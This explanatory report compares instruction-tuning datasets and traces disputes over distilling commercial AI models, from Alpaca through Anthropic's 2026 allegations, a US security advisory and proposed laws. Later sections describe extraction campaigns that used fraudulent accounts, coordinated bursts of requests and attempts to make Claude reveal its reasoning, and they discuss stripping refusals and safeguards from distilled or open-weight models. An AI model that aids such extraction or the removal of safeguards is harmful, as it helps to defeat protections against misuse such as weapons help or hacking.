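Comparing finished chatbots reveals little about the quality of their training data if their base models differ. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, avoided this problem by training the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA separately on each of twelve datasets, including Dolly 15k, OpenAssistant, Alpaca and ShareGPT. They then tested each model on factual knowledge, school mathematics, general reasoning, programming and questions in 11 languages.

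For 805 open-ended instructions, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, which generated Alpaca's training data. The "win rate" is how often GPT-4 preferred the tuned model's answer. All scores below are percentages.

| Tuning data | Average | Win rate | Knowledge | Maths | Reasoning | Languages | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 |
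| Dolly 15k | 30.5 | 13.7 | 45.6 | 18.0 | 28.4 | 46.5 | 31.0 |
| OpenAssistant | 36.9 | 58.1 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 39.6 | 33.4 | 31.9 |
| Alpaca | 29.0 | 21.9 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 29.9 |
| ShareGPT | 42.0 | 70.5 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 |
| Four human-written sets | 39.2 | 35.0 | 50.2 | 38.5 | 39.6 | 47.0 | 25.0 |
| The same four plus three GPT-generated sets | 45.2 | 56.5 | 49.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 35.9 |

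Dolly 15k did slightly better than Alpaca on average, with fewer than a third as many examples. Its biggest advantage was on the language test, which supplies a passage containing the answer, and Dolly's Wikipedia exercises may have helped. Alpaca was better at open-ended requests, although neither was good. So a business that switched from Alpaca to Dolly 15k lost little performance overall.

OpenAssistant was much closer to ShareGPT, the strongest of the GPT-generated sets, on open-ended requests. Part of the remaining gap reflects GPT-4's bias toward long answers. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 across models between the win rate and the average number of unique tokens per answer. ShareGPT's answers averaged 358 tokens, OpenAssistant's 213, Dolly's 91 and Alpaca's 65. But length does not explain why ShareGPT also led the other three in knowledge, mathematics and coding.

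The results also explain why Databricks did not just reuse older human-written data. Researchers had already converted many academic datasets into instructions. Training on one such collection, Flan V2, raised LLaMA's knowledge score to 50.6%, but the resulting model's win rate on open-ended requests was only 3.2%. Ghodsi had something like this in mind when he told VentureBeat that other models businesses could use "won't talk to you like Dolly 2.0."

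Businesses that avoided GPT-generated data could recover much of the lost performance by mixing the human-written datasets, though not in coding. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA averaged 53.6% with the human-written mixture, about three points below the 56.7% it averaged with the mixture that included GPT-generated data. Both models trailed ChatGPT, which averaged 72.3%, by at least 15 points.

Those averages may understate the loss to users. Wang and colleagues also had 18 researchers and students judge answers to 332 requests, and concluded that GPT-generated data gave "a large performance boost". They then tested safety by prompting the 13-billion-parameter models to produce hateful text. The model tuned on Dolly 15k did so 79% of the time, barely less than untuned LLaMA. The rate was 58% for Alpaca, 5% for OpenAssistant and 2.5% for ShareGPT. A company that chose Dolly for its licence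 would have had to add its own safeguards.

### What students learned from ChatGPT

Another 2023 experiment suggested that businesses unable to use GPT-generated data were missing less than its popularity implied. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models on a broad collection of ChatGPT conversations, including about 50,000 from ShareGPT. They noted that they could collect this data without using OpenAI's service. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

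Tests with known answers gave different results. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the untuned 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20%, the model trained on ChatGPT conversations scored 15%, and ChatGPT scored 31%. Training on more conversations did not improve factual knowledge or coding, but it did change the style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the model with the most training. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the tuned models had learned to sound like ChatGPT, and that crowd workers had missed their errors.

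Imitating ChatGPT on one kind of task worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, and training the same LLaMA model on them raised its score from 20% to 27%.

Wang and colleagues disagreed with the broader conclusion because their ShareGPT model had improved on several tests. The difference in knowledge scores may partly come from the test format. Gudibande and colleagues put five solved examples in each knowledge prompt, while Wang and colleagues gave none, so their untuned model may have lost marks for not knowing what form the answer should take. The format cannot explain the rise in mathematics scores from 14.5% to 27%, because Wang and colleagues did include solved examples in that test. ShareGPT probably taught some skills, but both groups agree that a better base model improved results more.

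Gudibande and colleagues found that imitating ChatGPT by training on its outputs was useful mainly for developers who already had a strong base model and wanted to avoid paying people to write instruction data. Databricks took on that expense to create Dolly 15k.

### Teacher models that permit distillation

Developers can now avoid both OpenAI's terms and the cost of having people write the data, because several companies have released strong models whose output may be used to train other models. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence and expressly allowed distillation. Meta's licences for Llama 3.1 and later versions also allow it, subject to the naming rule, though the very largest companies need Meta's permission to use the models at all. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under Apache 2.0, which places no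 conditions on a model's output.

A developer can therefore repeat Stanford's procedure with an OpenAI model and sell the resulting chatbot if the model is gpt-oss and runs on the developer's own machines. Renting an open-weight model from a cloud company is more complicated because the customer also accepts that company's terms.

DeepSeek's results also went well beyond the imitation of style that Gudibande and colleagues had found. DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, most of which showed step-by-step reasoning. A model with 32 billion parameters trained this way solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The same base model reached 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead of on R1's examples. But the models built on Llama stayed under Meta's licence, just as Alpaca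 had inherited LLaMA's.

Teacher models with permissive licenses solve the licensing problem, but the data they generate is still not written by people. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that synthetic data moves decisions about how a model should behave away from contributors, such as OpenAssistant's volunteers, and towards the people who prompt the teacher model.

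Some developers prefer to avoid model-generated text altogether. In June 2025, EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. They used the Data Provenance Initiative's records to pick instruction datasets for it and left out those generated by models. Most of the collection is material suited to pretraining, such as code, books and research papers. It can replace the unlicensed web text used to train a base model, but a developer would still need data like Dolly 15k or OpenAssistant to turn that model into a chatbot.

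## From dataset licences to government action on distillation

Stanford and Databricks publicly applied OpenAI's competing-model clause to themselves. Large companies soon faced accusations of secretly training on ChatGPT's output. By 2026, US security agencies were accusing Chinese companies of unauthorised distillation (distillation that the teacher model's owner has forbidden), and members of Congress were proposing laws in response.

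### Bard and ByteDance

On 29 March 2023, sixteen days after Stanford released Alpaca, the technology news site The Information reported that Google had trained its chatbot Bard on ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT. Android Authority's *Google accused of ripping off OpenAI's ChatGPT* (2023) repeats The Information's claim that Jacob Devlin, a prominent Google researcher, had resigned over this. According to Thurrott, some Google employees thought that using the conversations would break OpenAI's terms, and one source told The Information that Google had since stopped using them.

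Google replied that "Bard is not trained on any data from ShareGPT or ChatGPT." 9to5Google pointed out that this did not firmly rule out earlier training. The only public evidence was unnamed sources and Google's denial. Even if the report was right, ShareGPT's users had generated the conversations, so Google was in much the same position as anyone who downloads someone else's dataset. Whether it had broken a contract would have depended on whether it was itself an OpenAI customer.

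ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was more clearly bound, because it had used OpenAI's service directly. In December 2023 The Verge reported on leaked internal documents about Project Seed, ByteDance's effort to build a language model. According to the summary in The Decoder's *OpenAI bans TikTok company Bytedance from ChatGPT due to possible data theft*, ByteDance used OpenAI's API at nearly every stage, including training, and employees discussed hiding the evidence through "data desensitization".

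OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account while it investigated, although it described the company's use as minimal. In The Star's *TikTok owner ByteDance says use of OpenAI technology in compliance* (2023), ByteDance maintained that it had followed the terms and that a small group of engineers had used the API in an experimental model early in the year. In Caixin's *ByteDance Rebuts Claims It Violated OpenAI Terms of Use* (2023), it also said that it had introduced safeguards against breaches in April.

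A later report fits that defence. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*, relays The Information's account that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade researchers that year to distil competitors' models and accepted that progress would be slower. Models from several smaller Chinese companies have since overtaken ByteDance's. This is weak evidence that distillation helps, since the companies differed in many other ways, but it suggests that obeying the clause may have held ByteDance back more than it did a university laboratory.

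### OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek

The dispute reached the White House in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1. Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025) reported that OpenAI had told the Financial Times it had seen evidence of distillation by the Chinese company, in breach of OpenAI's terms. *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, publicly repeated the accusation.

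OpenAI published no proof at the time. The most specific detail came from Bloomberg, which reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen large amounts of data leaving through OpenAI developer accounts in late 2024. According to Data Center Dynamics, Microsoft believed those accounts were linked to DeepSeek. Even if they were, that would not show what DeepSeek did with the data.

DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, in material that accompanied its R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025. It acknowledged that the web pages in its pretraining data included text written by OpenAI's models. By then almost any developer who collected web pages would have picked up some ChatGPT output, so traces of ChatGPT in a model's answers are poor evidence of deliberate copying.

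### What Anthropic alleged in February 2026

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gave far more detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February. The company accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so it alleged a breach of its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service.

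| Laboratory | Exchanges | What the requests targeted | How Anthropic identified the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, vision | Metadata matched senior employees' public profiles |
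| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Metadata, infrastructure and the timing of MiniMax's product plans |

The average is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for one busy customer. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by comparing accounts, which sent near-identical requests in coordinated bursts and in some cases shared payment methods. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

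Some of this went beyond Stanford's method. Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria so that Claude could act as a reward model. A reward model scores the student model's own attempts during trial-and-error training, so the student can improve without being trained on the teacher's text.

Anthropic published totals, a description of its methods and an approximation of one prompt, but not the request logs or account records that would let outsiders check the attribution. It said some other AI companies had seen the same activity on their own services, but did not name them. None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the allegations. Anthropic later made a larger accusation against Alibaba, involving 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts, according to Stan.

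### The joint advisory of September 2026

The US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation then endorsed the accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), and alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

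The agencies had access to intelligence that companies lack, so the fact that they agree with Anthropic is some evidence for its allegations. But what they published about DeepSeek and Moonshot is mostly lists of the models and skills that each company allegedly copied, with some mistakes. The agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, before either of those models, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 weren't released until August and September. DeepSeek updated V3 later that year, which could explain why the agencies named those two models, but not the dates they gave.

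The Moonshot list includes gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that Moonshot could run on its own machines and distil without breaching OpenAI's terms. Its inclusion suggests that the agencies listed every American model they believed Moonshot had distilled, whether or not the owner had forbidden it.

They also called DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had stated in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, so this is a fair criticism of people who took $5.6 million as the whole cost, but less so of DeepSeek.

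The agencies said the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, but made no further claim about its role. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, found that government documents encourage distillation but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

### How the later cases differ from Alpaca

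| | Alpaca | ByteDance's Project Seed | Campaigns that Anthropic alleged in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 52,002 examples | OpenAI called the use minimal | More than 16 million exchanges |
| Openness | Stanford published the data, prompt and code | Internal project | Secret collection; some of the companies released the resulting models |
| User | University researchers | A company with its own account | Companies barred from the service |
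| Concealment | None | Employees allegedly discussed hiding evidence | False identities and resold access |
| Harm alleged | Possible competition with OpenAI, which Stanford raised itself | Building a rival model | Lost revenue advantage, weaker safeguards, threats to national security |

The Reuters investigation includes the closest successors to Alpaca. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described collecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them with another OpenAI model and training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. Like Stanford, they published their method, but their dataset was smaller than Stanford's. A definition of unauthorised distillation based only on the competing-model clause might cover both these researchers and MiniMax.

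The contractual question from 2023 also partly applies here. A laboratory whose employees open accounts, even under false names, has presumably accepted the terms. If it buys access from a reseller, it could argue that only the reseller had a contract with Anthropic, though a court might treat the reseller as the laboratory's agent.

The American companies can argue that using false identities to obtain a service is fraud, an argument they did not have against Stanford. Henderson and Lemley's case for preemption concerns contracts that restrict the reuse of text, so a fraud claim would probably survive even if copyright law overrode the competing-model clause. Collecting a judgment from a company in China would still be difficult, which is one reason the American companies turned to their government.

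### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also doubts that the public evidence shows a large effect.

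DeepSeek's numbers support Lambert's doubts. Its 150,000 exchanges made up less than 1% of Anthropic's total, and DeepSeek used over five times as many examples when it distilled R1 into smaller models. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are much harder to dismiss. Volume is an imperfect guide in either direction, since Alpaca's 52,000 examples were tiny compared with LLaMA's pretraining text but still changed how the model behaved.

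Experiments on distillation do not settle the argument either. Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained on ChatGPT's output mostly picked up its style, but DeepSeek's smaller models later improved a great deal when trained on R1's worked reasoning. American companies often hide the full reasoning of their best models, which would explain why, by Anthropic's account, both DeepSeek and Moonshot tried to get Claude to reveal or reconstruct its reasoning. Measuring what they gained would require training the same model with and without Claude's output, which only the laboratories could do.

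Anthropic's policy argument depends on how much distillation has contributed to Chinese progress. The company supports US export controls on advanced chips to China and says that rapid Chinese progress has wrongly made those controls look ineffective. It argues that this progress depends in significant part on American models, and that extracting capabilities at scale requires advanced chips. If distillation is a minor factor, Chinese progress is better evidence that developers can work around a chip shortage. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. In July, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that Anthropic was citing distillation in a call for tighter controls.

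### Safeguards and national security

In 2023, Stanford worried that Alpaca lacked adequate safety measures, but its concern was that the chatbot might insult or misinform people. Anthropic argues that a distilled model can acquire dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or hacking, without the original model's protections. Foreign governments could then use those abilities for military purposes or surveillance, and anyone could download the model if its developer released the parameters.

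A company that runs its own model can monitor requests and ban accounts, but these safeguards cannot pass to a student model because they are not part of the answers it learns from. Refusals do appear in those answers, so a student can learn them. In Wang and colleagues' safety test, the model tuned on ShareGPT conversations rarely produced hateful text, so ChatGPT's caution had apparently carried over. A developer who wanted only the teacher's skills could drop the refusals from the data. Whether Anthropic's prediction that distilled models are "unlikely to retain those safeguards" holds therefore depends on what the developer chooses to keep.

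Z.AI is the agencies' most worrying example. In a joint investigation with the House's committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited an American developer's finding that Z.AI's newest open-weight model could build complete software exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release five months earlier. According to the committees, removing the safeguards from such a model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. That would be true of an open-weight model however its developer had trained it. Restricting distillation might delay the next such model, but it would not affect the ones already available.

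AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), another Reuters investigation, drew on more than 80 papers and patents to show that Chinese military researchers had trained systems on output from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The documents do not establish that this made Chinese weapons or defences much better.

### The objection that AI companies did the same

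Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique, and the American accusers partly agree. Anthropic calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method" and notes that companies routinely distil their own models, but it objects to copying a competitor's model without permission.

Critics reply that the American companies did not ask permission either. Johnson (2026) notes in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that media organisations, artists and others are suing the companies for allegedly training on their work without consent or payment. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

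This weakens the claim that training on someone else's output is theft in itself, but it does not excuse fake accounts, and a writer whose books trained Claude gains nothing when MiniMax copies Claude. Government officials can impose sanctions without asking a court to enforce terms of use, so sanctions would also spare AI companies the risk of winning a ruling that website owners could use against them.

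### Anthropic's new defences

Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) that, on early evidence, new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), this figure measures reasoning tokens extracted, so the reduction in ordinary answers may be different. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects.

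Anthropic's defences against distillation include tighter limits on access to Claude's reasoning, automatic detection and account bans (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). Anthropic puts the detection system's false-positive rate below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 1,000 mistakes per million legitimate cases. The company acknowledged that the defences cost it revenue and might disrupt honest customers, and it urged other providers to adopt similar ones so that distillers would not move elsewhere.

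If the reduction lasts, it will have achieved more than suspending ByteDance's account did in 2023, without any new law. Sacks suggested that such company defences could reduce the need for government intervention.

### Diplomacy, sanctions and bills

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already warned in July 2026 that Chinese companies could face financial sanctions or be placed on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. The same month, US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu and warned that some of it could amount to intellectual-property theft. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side said it was open to acting against actual theft but made no concrete commitments.

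Zhou found in mid-October that the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation, though Z.AI was already listed for other reasons. On 15 November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still calling for such sanctions and urging Congress to pass H.R. 8283, a House bill against the theft of American AI models. Five days later, the two House committees recommended that the government "impose costs on illicit extraction".

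Other measures dealt with related problems. The Commerce Department's rule on chips, which the Select Committee on the CCP welcomed in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), is the only measure in the table that was a rule rather than a proposal.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Has the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance against distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | House bill |
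| China FIREWALL Act | Bars federal agencies from using AI models from "foreign entities of concern" | House bill |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Bars the Defense Department from using listed Chinese models and models derived from them | Proposal |
| Commerce Department rule of 16 November | Blocks Chinese AI companies' remote access to advanced American chips | Issued |

Only the AI Cyber Defense Act directly addresses the copying of American models, and it contains no prohibitions. One of its sponsors, Representative Pat Harrigan, told Johnson that Chinese developers can stay six to twelve months behind American companies while spending 5 to 10% as much. His co-sponsor, George Whitesides, argued that each month of delay gives Americans time to build safeguards. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack in a way that excludes ordinary sharing among open-weight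 developers. Alpaca would meet a definition based on training on a stronger model's output, but not one that required concealment or fraud.

Restrictions on Chinese models would also hurt American businesses. The House committees found that American businesses adopt these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American systems, and that no American open-weight model competes with them on both price and performance.

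Section 1651 would go further in one respect than OpenAI's clause, which probably does not bind a developer who trains on someone else's GPT-generated dataset. The Senate's definition of a derivative model covers models substantially derived from a restricted system, including by distillation, even if someone else generated the training data. An American developer who trained a chatbot on answers from DeepSeek-R1, as DeepSeek's licence expressly allows, could therefore be unable to sell it to the Defense Department.
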